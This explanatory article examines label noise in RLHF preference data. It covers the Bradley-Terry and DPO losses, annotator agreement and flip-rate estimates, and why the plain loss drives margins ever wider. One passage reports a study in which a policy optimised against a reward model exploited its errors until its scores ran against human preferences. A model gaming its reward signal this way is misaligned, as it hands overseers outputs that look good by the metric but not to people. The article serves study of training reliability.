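# Label noise in preference data and the label-smoothed Bradley-Terry loss

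## How human comparisons become a training loss

Label noise in preference data means wrong, arbitrary or disputed judgements among the comparisons that developers use to train language models. In each comparison, a person or, often now, another language model reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Training then makes responses like the picked ones more likely. Label smoothing slightly changes the loss function, the quantity that training minimises, so that no single judgement is treated as certainly correct.

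Developers collect comparisons because they are often easier to get than demonstrations or scores. A language model fresh from pretraining simply continues text, so someone has to show it which continuations people want. Experts can write model answers, but Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues note in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) that relative judgements are often easier to collect. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari players on people's choices between clips one to two seconds long. They found that in some domains people could compare clips more easily than score them. The general method is now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

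### From a choice to a probability

Lambert's *Lecture 2*, part of a course on RLHF, gives an example in which the prompt asks for one sentence on why the sky is blue. One response names Rayleigh scattering and explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The other attributes the color to the way light interacts with "the atmosphere and stuff". The annotator picks the first.

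Each entry in the dataset is a preference pair, consisting of a prompt, a response labeled "chosen" and a response labeled "rejected". In this basic form, the pair doesn't record how much better the chosen response was or whether a second annotator would have agreed. Some projects ask annotators for more than one comparison at a time. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) had annotators rank between four and nine responses to a prompt, then split each ranking into all its pairs, which gives 6 pairs from four responses and 36 from nine.

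A reward model gives a response a single score. Developers usually build one from a language model by adding a small linear layer, which turns the network's internal state at the last token into one number. The model scores the chosen and rejected responses separately, each together with the prompt. The margin, Δ, is the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score. If the Rayleigh answer gets 2.3 and the vague one 1.3, the margin is 1.

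A margin is not yet a prediction about what an annotator will do. The link is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a method for ranking things from paired comparisons. Each item has a positive strength, and a judge prefers item i to item j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). Since a network can output any number, including negative ones, the strength becomes e raised to the score. Dividing top and bottom by the chosen response's strength leaves only the margin:

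P(chosen preferred) = e^(r_c) / (e^(r_c) + e^(r_r)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)) = σ(Δ)

Here r_c and r_r are the scores of the chosen and rejected responses, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a margin (r_c − r_r) of 1 gives 0.731. The margin is the logarithm of the odds that the annotator picks the chosen response, so a margin of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1, and a margin of 4 means about 55 to 1. Christiano and colleagues compare this with Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives an estimate of who will win.

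The analogy with chess has limits. Lambert calls the model a useful approximation, not a law of nature, and *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) points out that reward models have far fewer comparisons per item. In a public arena that ranks chatbots, 130 models had been compared more than 1.7 million times, an average of over 26,000 comparisons for each model. A response in a reward-model dataset is typically compared with one other response, once. That is too little to estimate its strength directly, so the network has to infer it from features that the response shares with others. Sun and colleagues prove that a network can do this, under assumptions about how smooth the true reward is, with an error that shrinks as the data grow. Sparse data also make label noise harder to correct. If the annotator got the sky pair wrong,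 there is no other label for that pair, so any correction has to come from similar pairs elsewhere in the data.

### From a probability to a loss

Training adjusts the network so that the choices in the dataset become as probable as possible under the model. If the choices are independent, their probabilities multiply. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and flipping the sign turns a quantity to maximise into one to minimise. The result for a single pair is the plain loss:

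loss = −log σ(Δ) = log(1 + e^(−Δ))

Both forms appear in the literature, and they are the same function. With natural logarithms it takes these values:

| Margin Δ | Predicted probability of the label | Plain loss |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018 | 4.018 |
| −1 | 0.269 | 1.313 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 |

A reward model that scores the two sky answers equally gives each a 50% chance of being preferred, so its loss is 0.693, the logarithm of 2. The loss falls to 0.313 at a margin of 1 and to 0.018 at a margin of 4. The top of the table shows the effect of a wrong label. Suppose the reward model scores the Rayleigh answer 4 points above the vague one, but the annotator clicked the wrong button. The margin is then −4 and the loss is 4.018, about 220 times the loss with the correct label, even though the reward model ranked the answers correctly.

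The plain loss is a special case of binary cross-entropy, the standard loss for yes-or-no prediction. If the model predicts an event with probability p and the target is t, the cross-entropy is

−[t · log p + (1 − t) · log(1 − p)]

When t = 1, the second term is zero, leaving −log p. Replacing p with σ(Δ) gives the plain loss. So a reward model is a classifier that predicts which response the annotator chose, with a target of exactly 1 for every pair.

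Christiano and colleagues (2017) wrote out both terms of the loss and allowed targets that were less than certain. For each pair of clips, their dataset stored a distribution over the two. A clear preference put all the weight on one clip, and a judgment of "equally good" put half on each. They dropped pairs that the person could not compare. With half the weight on each side, the cross-entropy is lowest at a margin of 0, so a tie pulls the two scores together. Stiennon and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, and later Ouyang and colleagues wrote the loss for language models with the first term only. In Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the loss is one line of code that applies the log of the logistic function to the difference of the scores. That line omits t, which makes it easy to miss that the formula contains a target.

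### Only the difference between the scores counts

Adding 100 to both scores of the sky pair leaves the margin at 1 and the loss at 0.313. More generally, Rafailov and colleagues state that two reward functions predict the same preferences if their difference depends only on the prompt. A score of 2.3 therefore has no meaning by itself, and developers fix the zero point by convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their reward model so that the answers written by their annotators had an average score of 0, and Stiennon and colleagues did the same with the human-written summaries in their dataset.

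The size of the difference between two scores matters because the Bradley-Terry model converts it into a probability. Doubling every score raises the margin of the sky pair from 1 to 2 and the predicted probability from 0.731 to 0.881. Whether this affects downstream users depends on how they use the scores.

In best-of-n selection, the language model produces n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores each, and the user receives the one with the highest score. Doubling all the scores doesn't change which response is chosen. Sun and colleagues therefore argue that a reward model for such uses needs to rank responses correctly but doesn't need to give accurate probabilities. Best-of-n requires no further training of the language model, but the model must generate n responses for every query. When Rafailov and colleagues tried the method on dialogue, the gains levelled off at around 128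 responses per query, and they considered it impractical even for moderate n.

### Training a language model against the scores

The more common course is to train the language model itself, and here the size of the scores does matter. In this setting the literature calls the language model a policy, written π, because it assigns a probability to every possible response. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy so that its responses score highly with the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, did this with an early language model and added a penalty for moving too far from the original. The usual objective is to maximise the average, over prompts x and the policy's own responses y, of

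r(x, y) − β · log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

The reference model, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the language model from before this stage. The logarithm is positive when the policy is more likely than the reference model to give the response. Its average is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, so the term is called the KL penalty. The constant β sets the penalty's strength.

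Stiennon and colleagues explain that the penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of response and keeps its responses close to those on which the reward model was trained. They also trained several policies against one reward model, with penalties of different strengths, and asked annotators to compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but further optimisation made them worse even as their predicted quality kept rising, and eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with human preferences. The experiment did not separate the reward model's errors due to bad labels from those due to limited data, but a policy can exploit either kind.

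Rafailov and colleagues use the known result that the best policy under this objective multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by e^(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. Because this policy depends only on the ratio r/β, doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. A reward model with inflated margins therefore weakens the KL penalty unless the developer rescales the scores first. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

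### DPO: the same loss without a reward model

The formula for the best policy also works in reverse. Given a policy, one can solve for the reward under which it would be the best one:

r(x, y) = β · log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β · log Z(x)

The term Z(x) is the rescaling constant, a sum over every possible response that no one can compute in practice. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from another. This cancellation makes direct preference optimisation (DPO) possible. Rafailov and colleagues use the first term as the score, which they call the implicit reward, and put the difference between two such scores into the plain loss. Training then adjusts the language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model or newly sampled responses.

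The two methods thus share the loss −log σ(Δ) and differ in what the margin consists of. With y_c for the chosen response and y_r for the rejected one:

- Reward model: Δ = r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)
- DPO: Δ = β · log[π(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_c | x)] − β · log[π(y_r | x) / π_ref(y_r | x)]

If the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, both logarithms for the sky pair are 0, so the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.693. Suppose training then raises the log-probability of the Rayleigh answer by 6 and lowers that of the vague answer by 4. With β at 0.1, one of the values that Rafailov and colleagues tried, the margin becomes 0.1 × (6 + 4) = 1 and the loss falls to 0.313. A margin of 4 would take a combined shift of 40 at this β, but only 4 with β at 1. The same margin can therefore reflect very different shifts in log-probability, depending on β.

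Here too only the difference counts, so the DPO loss can fall even when the chosen response becomes less likely. For example, if the log-probability of the Rayleigh answer falls by 5 and that of the vague answer falls by 15, the margin is again 1. Lambert's *Lecture 6* illustrates this risk with a training run of a small open model.

Both methods are in current use. According to Lambert's textbook, most preference tuning still relies on Bradley-Terry models, and his lecture lists several open models from 2025 trained with DPO or a variant, including Olmo 3 and Nemotron 3. He thinks DPO produces a good model but not the best one. He adds that most DPO data is now labeled by a strong language model instead of a person, which changes the source of the errors but doesn't remove them.

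### When the label may be wrong

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that annotators will sometimes choose the lower-scored response. At a margin of 1, it gives that response a 27% chance of being chosen. The chance falls to 1.8% at a margin of 4 and to less than one in 20,000 at a margin of 10. Annotators are not that reliable even when the margin is large, because they misread, click the wrong button, or disagree about what makes an answer good.

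Christiano and colleagues allowed for wrong labels by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random, reasoning that people make mistakes at a constant rate however obvious the right choice is. Half of those random answers would be right by chance, so the predicted probability of a wrong label never drops below 5%. Label smoothing instead leaves the predicted probability unchanged and lowers the target from 1 to something like 0.9. In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) make an assumption similar to Christiano's, that each label has a fixed probability of being the reverse of the true preference, but derive a third loss.

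## How reliable human preference labels are

Calling a label reversed assumes that the pair has a true label. Some pairs do, but the literature uses "noise" for at least four different things, and whether a true label exists depends on which one an author means.

### Four things called noise

An annotator who means to pick the Rayleigh answer may click on the vague one by mistake, or choose it after skimming. In both cases the pair has a true label, which is the choice the same person would have made with more care. Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collected the dialogue comparisons in Anthropic's HH (helpful and harmless) dataset. They found it easier to encourage careful work on a platform that let them pay by the hour instead of by the task. Other projects rely on attention checks. For *Memory-Aware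 Reward Modeling* (2026), people judged pairs of chatbot answers to their own past queries, with one answer in each pair based on a profile of their personal memories. The researchers discarded 151 of 972 judgments because of failed attention checks, incomplete pairs or other irregularities.

In a near-tie, such as two responses that both explain Rayleigh scattering well and differ only in wording, an annotator who has to pick one does so more or less at random, and neither choice is a mistake. The probability of preferring either response is near 0.5, so a label that treats one as the certain winner is wrong. Ziegler and colleagues warned that their comparisons had no unambiguous ground truth, especially when the outputs were similar. They agreed with one another on about 60% of choices among four responses, where guessing would give 25%. They agreed with their hired annotators on only 38%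 of choices in one task and 46% in another, so near-ties can't explain all of the disagreement.

Annotators can also disagree permanently because they want different things. Some want one plain sentence about the sky and others want the physics. Each person has a true label and would give it again next week, but the pair has no single true label until someone decides whose preference counts. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators, who can extend the developer's own judgment, supply evidence about what is good, or hold the authority to decide. An annotator who departs from the developer's judgment is wrong under the first role, but under the third a dissenting choice is a vote and there is nothing to correct. The paper places the HH dataset's annotators in the evidence role, because Bai and colleagues let crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless"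 as they saw fit and hoped to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd.

Finally, annotators may share a preference that the developer doesn't want the model to learn, such as one for longer answers. Bai and colleagues told their workers that lying isn't helpful but didn't expect much fact-checking, and the workers often preferred responses with web links that didn't work. Such a comparison has a true label if the developer has a standard independent of the annotators' judgment, such as whether the link opens. But asking more annotators won't reveal that label, since they are likely to make the same mistake.

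### Who agreed with whom

Most published figures don't distinguish these causes because they measure only how often two people picked the same response. Some projects compared annotators with the researchers who hired them, and others compared annotators with each other. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowd workers judged helpfulness and safety separately, and the researchers also collected single overall judgments for comparison. In *TaP* (2025), three native Chinese-speaking PhD students labeled 300 pairs. *AttuneBench* (2026), a benchmark of emotional intelligence in conversation, reports agreement for each pairing of its three annotators.

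| Source | People compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Annotators with researchers | 77 ± 2% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Researchers with each other | 73 ± 4% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Annotators who labeled the training data, with each other | 72.6 ± 1.5% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Annotators who labeled none of it, with each other | 77.3 ± 1.3% |
| Bai and colleagues | Researchers with crowd workers | about 63% |
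| *Safe RLHF* | Crowd workers with each other, helpfulness only | 69.00% |
| *Safe RLHF* | The same, safety only | 66.53% |
| *Safe RLHF* | The same, one overall judgment | 61.65% |
| *TaP* | PhD students with each other | close to 80% |
| *AttuneBench* | Each pairing of three annotators | 49.1%, 61.2%, 62.6% |

Later papers most often quote two agreement rates, about 63% for Anthropic and 72.6% for InstructGPT, the model that Ouyang and colleagues trained, but these measure different things. The Anthropic figure is the agreement between crowd workers and Anthropic's researchers, which Bai and colleagues called poor. They had chosen workers mainly for the quality of their writing in the dialogues, assuming that good writers would also be good judges, and had not filtered anyone by agreement. The InstructGPT figure is the agreement among contractors who had passed a screening test.

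Stiennon and colleagues found that researchers agreed with each other less on harder summaries, with agreement falling from about 80% on the easiest to about 65% on the hardest. Agreement reached about 95% on comparisons they had discussed. This suggests that much of their disagreement came from one of them overlooking something, although they may also have persuaded each other. Differing priorities may be another cause. In the Safe RLHF figures, agreement was lowest when workers had to give one overall judgment, as we would expect if some put helpfulness first and others put safety first.

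Newer datasets with several annotators per pair don't show human agreement improving. In *SocialArena* (2026), a benchmark of social intelligence, three annotators chose among four labels for every sample. All three agreed on 39.18% of samples, exactly two on 52.54%, and no two on 8.29%. On average, two annotators agreed about 57% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. *AttuneBench* attributes its low agreement to genuine differences in preference and notes that the two annotators who agreed least were also the furthest apart demographically, though with only three annotators this could easily be a coincidence.

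Asking the same person twice is a better way to separate lasting disagreement from wavering. Ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* came back after three days and judged 75 of their pairs in total again without seeing their earlier answers. They picked the same side 68.0% of the time. The rate was 58.6% for the 29 pairs where they had first called one answer slightly better and 73.9% for the 46 where they had called it much better, but with so few pairs the difference could be due to chance. A move to "about the same" also counted as a change, so not every change was a reversal. Still, when people change about a third of their own answers, some of their disagreement with others will have little to do with values.

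### From agreement to a flip rate

An agreement rate is not an error rate. When two people disagree about which response is better, at most one of them has the label wrong, and when they agree they may both have it wrong. Suppose that every pair has a true label and that each annotator reverses it with probability η, independently of the other. They agree if both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate A is

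A = (1 − η)² + η²

Solving for the flip rate gives

η = (1 − √(2A − 1)) / 2

Agreement of 80% then corresponds to a flip rate of 0.11, 73% to 0.16 and 63% to 0.25. The equation has a second solution, 1 − η, which describes annotators who are usually wrong, and agreement alone can't rule that out. The equation has no solution for agreement below 50%, so it can't give a flip rate for the AttuneBench pairing at 49.1%.

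The 0.25 estimate for Anthropic assumes that researchers and crowd workers make mistakes equally often. If their flip rates are η₁ and η₂, the relation becomes 2A − 1 = (1 − 2η₁)(1 − 2η₂). The crowd workers' flip rate would be 37% if the researchers never erred and 34% if the researchers erred 10% of the time.

The simple model fits one dataset fairly well. In the training data of Stiennon and colleagues, annotators agreed with each other 72% of the time, which gives a flip rate of about 0.17. Taking the majority of three annotators should cut that rate to about 0.08 and raise agreement with the researchers from 72% to 78%. The reported rise was to 77%. But this check cannot detect errors that annotators and researchers share.

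When annotators make the same mistakes, they agree more often, so a flip rate estimated from their agreement is too low. For example, if 10% of pairs contain a dead link that leads every annotator to choose the wrong response, and annotators err independently at a rate of 0.15 on the rest, two annotators will agree on 77% of pairs. The formula then gives a flip rate of 0.13, but the true rate is 0.235.

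The formula also underestimates the average flip rate whenever the rate varies between pairs, as it does when some pairs are harder to judge than others. Suppose annotators never err on half the pairs and choose at random on the other half. Any two annotators agree on 75% of pairs, so the formula gives a flip rate of 0.15. The average is 0.25, if we assume that the randomly labelled pairs have a true label, and each pair's own rate is either 0 or 0.5. A majority vote wouldn't raise agreement in this example. It did in the summarisation data, so the disagreements there can't all have come from random choices.

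MultiPref is a dataset in which two crowd workers and two screened experts rated every pair on a five-point scale. It was built on the assumption that annotators within a group do not vary. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) reports that the two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of pairs, so about half the dataset has no majority expert label. On the 2,885 pairs where the crowd workers agreed with each other and the experts did too, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time.

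That may reflect a difference between experts and crowd workers, but if all four annotators made independent errors at a rate of about 0.18, and nobody declared ties, the groups would still contradict each other on roughly 9% of such pairs. Jha also found that the groups disagreed about equally often whether the two language models that wrote the responses were close or far apart in quality. This is some evidence against near-ties as the explanation, although a strong and a weak model can still produce two equally good answers to an easy prompt.

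### Where "20–40% noise" comes from

Papers on robust training often begin by stating that 20–40% of preference labels are noisy. A main source for this figure is *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024), which tabulates noise rates from six earlier papers. It defines a noisy preference as one that disagrees with the ground truth, such as a domain expert's choice.

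Only one row of the table concerns human labels. It gives 19–37% for MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, and cites *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). The human judges on MT-Bench were 58 people, mostly graduate students, whom Zheng and colleagues considered experts. Gao and colleagues mistakenly attribute these labels to crowd workers, who worked on the other dataset, Chatbot Arena.

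The 19–37% noise rate comes from subtracting agreement of 63–81% from 100%, so it measures how often judges disagree, not how often labels depart from ground truth. Zheng and colleagues measured agreement as the probability that two randomly selected judges give the same verdict on a randomly selected question. They allowed for computing it with or without ties, which probably explains why the range is so wide. Under the independence formula, 81% agreement means a flip rate of about 11%, not 19%.

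In the other rows, a model's choice differs from a human label 15–34% of the time for language models that judge MT-Bench answers, 22% for AI labels on summaries, more than 41% for AI labels on Meta's helpfulness and safety data, and between 21% and 37% for reward models on various datasets. The human label is taken as correct in these rates, so they can't be used to estimate how often human labels are wrong.

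Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) write in *ROPO* that many recent studies have observed noise of 20–40%, citing Gao and colleagues and the six papers in Gao and colleagues' table. They later put the usual noise rate at 20–30%, citing only Gao and colleagues, to explain why their method worked best when it discarded 20% or 30% of the data. A flip rate of roughly that size may well be right for some human datasets, but the cited evidence is one measurement of disagreement among graduate students and several measurements of models.

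### Looking for the wrong labels in Anthropic's data

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, tried to identify individual doubtful labels in HH. They trained ten reward models on the same pairs, shuffled differently for each model, and averaged each pair's margin across the ten. The mean margin was negative for about 25% of the training pairs, meaning that the models scored the rejected response higher on average even though they had been trained on these labels.

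Wang and colleagues give examples with a wide range of mean margins. One prompt asks for a singer's home address. The chosen response refuses, the rejected one supplies an address, and the mean margin is 9.16. Another prompt asks for help with an outdoor running routine. The chosen response asks what kind of running the user is interested in, the rejected one asks what kind of program, and the mean margin is 0.0027. A pair about studying efficiently for a test has a mean margin of −5.86, and they class its label as incorrect.

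As a check, they sorted the validation pairs by mean margin, divided them into groups of 500, and had GPT-4 relabel them. GPT-4's labels matched the original ones on 95.6% of the pairs with the highest margins, 54.4% of those with margins near zero, and 16.4% of those with the lowest. In the lowest group, GPT-4's label usually matched the reward models' preference rather than the human label.

The share of negative margins (25%) and the flip rate that the formula gives for 63% agreement (0.25) probably match by coincidence. The formula assumes that researchers and crowd workers err equally often, and the count of negative margins includes near-ties that happen to fall just below zero.

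A more serious objection is that neither the reward models nor GPT-4 is ground truth. The ten models learned from the same pairs, so averaging them removes the randomness of training but leaves any bias in the data. If a quarter of the annotators had consistently preferred terse answers, the models would have learned the majority's preference and given the terse labels negative margins, even though those labels weren't mistakes. GPT-4's labels may also favor the majority's preference. Wang and colleagues concede that these labels are imperfect and claim only that the mean margin is useful "to some extent". They also found that reward models trained only on the lowest-margin pairs did worse than guessing on the validation set, but the validation labels come from the same pool of annotators and so favor the majority too.

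Later work gives some reason to take the objection seriously. In *TaP*, language models agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, while human annotators agreed close to 80% of the time, so a consensus among models is easy to get. Jha found that three language models used as judges reversed their verdicts on 24% to 45% of pairs when the two responses swapped places. On the clear preferences in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a language-model judge matched the users' choices 59.6% of the time, and off-the-shelf reward models matched them 58.8% of the time on average. Both picked the personalised answer considerably more often than the users did. The users were judging answers to their own questions, so it is hard to see how the models could have been right and the users wrong.

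The extreme groups in the diagnosis are therefore good places to look for mistakes, but a negative margin alone doesn't show whether the annotator made one or had a preference that most annotators don't share.

### Noise models used in theory

To prove anything about a loss function, a theorist has to specify how the recorded labels arise. The simplest assumption is uniform flipping, in which every label has the same probability η of being the reverse of the true one. If p is the probability that a careful annotator prefers a given response, the probability that the dataset records this preference is

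(1 − η) · p + η · (1 − p)

At a true margin of 4, p is 0.982, and a flip rate η of 0.1 lowers the recorded probability to 0.886. The recorded probability can't exceed 1 − η, however large the true margin. Chowdhury and colleagues assume this kind of noise, as do Liang and colleagues, who call it standard. The assumption fits mistakes that people make at a constant rate.

Under Bradley-Terry randomness, by contrast, the chance that a label is reversed depends on how close the two responses' scores are. Gao and colleagues simulate this by dividing the true margin by a temperature γ before applying the logistic function. Setting γ = 1 gives the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, in which the lower-scored response wins 27% of the time at a margin of 1 and 1.8% of the time at a margin of 4. Setting γ = 2 raises those rates to 38% and 12%. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, define the same noise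 by multiplying the margin by a factor α, so labels approach pure guessing as α approaches 0. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* gives guarantees that cover both mislabeling and this kind of uncertainty.

It is debatable whether Bradley-Terry randomness should be called "noise". It is noise only if the higher-scored response counts as the true winner even when its lead is 0.01. The plain loss already assumes that labels are random in this way, and with enough data a reward model can recover the true margins from them, up to the factor γ.

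Gao and colleagues also use a Gaussian version, which adds a random error to each response's score and labels the response with the higher result as preferred. They mean it to imitate an imperfect reward model acting as the annotator. B-Pref, an earlier benchmark for robotics, simulated annotators who judge only the last part of a clip, skip pairs in which both clips are bad, or declare ties. Gao and colleagues leave out these behaviors as unrealistic for text, arguing that text annotators usually can't declare ties. Several of the newer datasets do allow ties, and in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* 148 of the 821 judgments left after filtering were ties.

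The most general assumption is that each pair has its own flip rate. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) argue that there is no basis for treating errors as independent of the content, and they estimate each pair's flip rate from features such as the lengths of the responses. The features include how much the two lengths differ but not which response is longer, so they can't capture a preference for longer responses, which reverses a label only when the shorter response is better.

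Pair-specific flip rates are more realistic than a uniform one but harder to estimate. Suppose annotators pick the Rayleigh answer 70% of the time. A careful annotator might prefer it with probability 0.7, with no flips. Or the probability might be 0.9, with a flip rate of 0.25 for this pair, since 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. Even an unlimited number of labels for the pair would not distinguish the two cases, and most datasets have only one label per pair.

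## Why the ordinary loss keeps widening margins

When a pair has a single label, a wider margin always lowers the plain loss. Training changes the scores at a rate that depends on the slope of the loss. Differentiating log(1 + e^(−Δ)) gives

d(loss)/dΔ = −e^(−Δ) / (1 + e^(−Δ)) = −(1 − σ(Δ))

The loss slopes downward as the margin grows, so gradient descent raises the margin. The size of the slope, 1 − σ(Δ), is the pair's gradient weight, and it equals the model's probability for the opposite choice. It is 0.5 when the scores are equal and 0.018 at a margin of 4. The weight is positive at every finite margin, so a wider margin always lowers the loss, though the loss never reaches zero.

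Mislabeled pairs often get the largest gradient weights. In the earlier misclick example, the margin is −4 and the weight is 0.982, about 55 times what it would be with the correct label.

DPO has the same gradient weight, but the probability of the chosen response can't exceed 1, so its implicit reward has a ceiling. The margin can therefore grow without limit only if the probability of the rejected response falls towards zero.

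### How fast the margin grows

Suppose that one margin starts at 0 and can move freely, without affecting any other pair. With a step size of 1, we can approximate gradient descent by a continuous process in which the margin rises at a rate equal to its gradient weight:

dΔ/dt = 1 / (1 + e^Δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 + e^Δ and integrating gives the time needed to reach a margin of Δ:

t = Δ + e^Δ − 1

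| Margin Δ | Gradient weight | Time to reach it from 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.269 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 152 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 22,035 |

At large margins the exponential dominates, so the margin grows roughly as log t and the loss falls roughly as 1/t. Each additional point of margin takes about 2.7 times as long as the one before. Correcting an apparent mistake is much quicker. A pair that starts at a margin of −4 reaches 0 in about 5 units of time, because its weight stays near 1 for most of the way. Going from 0 to 4 takes 58 units.

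These times apply to plain gradient descent. Developers usually train language models with Adam or a variant of it, which divides each step by the recent size of the gradient. A shrinking weight slows Adam less, so margins may grow faster than logarithmically.

### When the best margin is finite

Suppose four annotators label the sky pair and three of them pick the Rayleigh answer. Let Δ be that answer's score minus the other's. Three labels push the margin up with a combined weight of 3(1 − σ(Δ)), and the fourth pushes it down with a weight of σ(Δ). The pushes balance when σ(Δ) = 3/4, which means a margin of log 3 ≈ 1.10. If k of n annotators pick the Rayleigh answer, the best margin is

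Δ = log(k / (n − k))

The best margin is finite as long as each response gets at least one vote. If all four annotators agree, or if there is only one annotator, it is infinite. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) objects that the plain loss sets this target even when one response is only slightly better. Azar and colleagues had analysed the overfitting this causes in DPO, and the paper points out that reward models have the same problem.

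Most pairs have one label, but a network can rarely change one margin without changing others. If annotators disagree about several similar pairs and the network can't distinguish them, their labels act like split votes on a single pair, and the best margin is finite. A larger network may use incidental details to distinguish the pairs and fit each label separately. Once it can fit every label at once, scaling up its scores always lowers the loss, so no finite margins minimize it.

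### The same problem in logistic regression

This is exact for a reward model whose network is frozen except for the final layer. The model's score is a weighted sum of features, so the margin is the same weighted sum of the differences between the two responses' features. Minimising the plain loss is then logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no prediction. The data are linearly separable if some set of weights gives every pair a positive margin. Doubling those weights doubles every margin and lowers every pair's loss, so no finite weights minimise the loss. Ordinary regression doesn't have this problem, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, because its targets are specific numbers that finite weights can match.

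Separability doesn't depend on whether the labels are right. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that data with at least as many independent features as examples are always separable. A final layer with 4,096 features could therefore fit 4,096 randomly labeled pairs if their feature differences are linearly independent. Training the whole network gives it far more freedom to fit the labels than training only the final layer.

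Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) showed in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that when gradient descent runs on separable data, the weights grow in proportion to log t and the loss falls as 1/t, as with the single free margin above. The direction of the weights converges very slowly to the one that keeps the closest examples as far as possible from the boundary between the two classes. This happens from any starting point and with any sufficiently small step size.

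Soudry and colleagues also trained an image classifier for 4,000 epochs (passes through the training data). Between epochs 50 and 4,000, its error on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but its loss on the same images rose from 0.52 to 1.18. The classifier made fewer mistakes but was more confident in those it made. They conclude that a rising validation loss needn't mean the model is getting worse. This conclusion is reassuring for best-of-n selection, but less so when a policy trains against the scores, because inflated margins weaken the KL penalty.

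The reassurance doesn't extend to very noisy labels either. Wu and colleagues studied data in which the labels follow a logistic model, the same kind of randomness that Bradley-Terry assumes, and the features outnumber the examples. They prove that gradient descent with a well-chosen stopping time recovers the true probabilities as the data grow. If gradient descent runs until it converges, the model's loss on new data is unbounded and its probabilities stay wrong. In a simulation with 2,000 features and 1,000 examples, the error rate also rose once the model began to fit every training label.

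### One comparison against a thousand

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example that can be worked out by hand. It replaces language-model responses with a three-armed bandit, a problem with three options ("arms") that each pay a fixed reward. The true reward is 1 for arm 1 and 0 for arms 2 and 3. Each arm has its own adjustable score, with no network connecting them. The dataset compares arm 1 with arm 2 a thousand times and with arm 3 once.

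Under the Bradley-Terry model, arm 1 wins any comparison with probability 0.73. It should therefore beat arm 2 in about 731 of their 1,000 comparisons, which gives an estimated gap of log(731/269) ≈ 1.00, almost exactly right. Arm 1 and arm 3 are compared only once, so the best estimate puts the winner infinitely far above the loser. If arm 1 wins, the size of the gap is wrong but the ranking is correct. If arm 3 wins, which happens with probability 0.27, a policy that maximises the estimated reward will choose arm 3 and earn 0 instead of 1. This can happen without any labelling error, because the Bradley-Terry model gives the worse arm some chance of winning.

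Zhu, Jordan and Jiao turn the example into a theorem by letting each of n comparisons involve arm 3 with probability 1/n. Arm 3 then appears exactly once about 37% of the time and wins that comparison 27% of the time, so the bad case has a probability of about 0.10. They prove that, for any n above 500, the loss on new comparisons exceeds the best possible loss by an arbitrarily large amount with probability at least 0.09. More data would solve the problem if each pair's share of the comparisons stayed fixed. But preference datasets grow mostly by adding new responses, so nearly every response is rarely compared, like arm 3, although a network can also learn from similar responses.

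The widening gap does harm well before it becomes infinite. Suppose arm 3 wins its comparison, all scores start equal, and the loss is an average over the 1,001 comparisons. In the continuous-time approximation, the gap between arms 1 and 2 is close to its correct value after about 10 units of time. Arm 3 overtakes arm 1 after about 600 units, but takes about 100,000 units to build a lead of 5. A developer who stopped training at 100 units would have the right ranking and a good estimate of the well-measured gap.

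### Does it matter if training stops early?

It is reasonable to object that an infinite optimum hardly matters if training ends long before margins become very large. Developers do stop early. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao cite the finding of Ouyang and colleagues that a reward model's test loss can rise after a single epoch. In their own experiments, reward models with 125 million to 3 billion parameters began to overfit after one or two epochs. The reward models that Wang and colleagues trained on HH were also far from fitting every label, as the many negative mean margins show.

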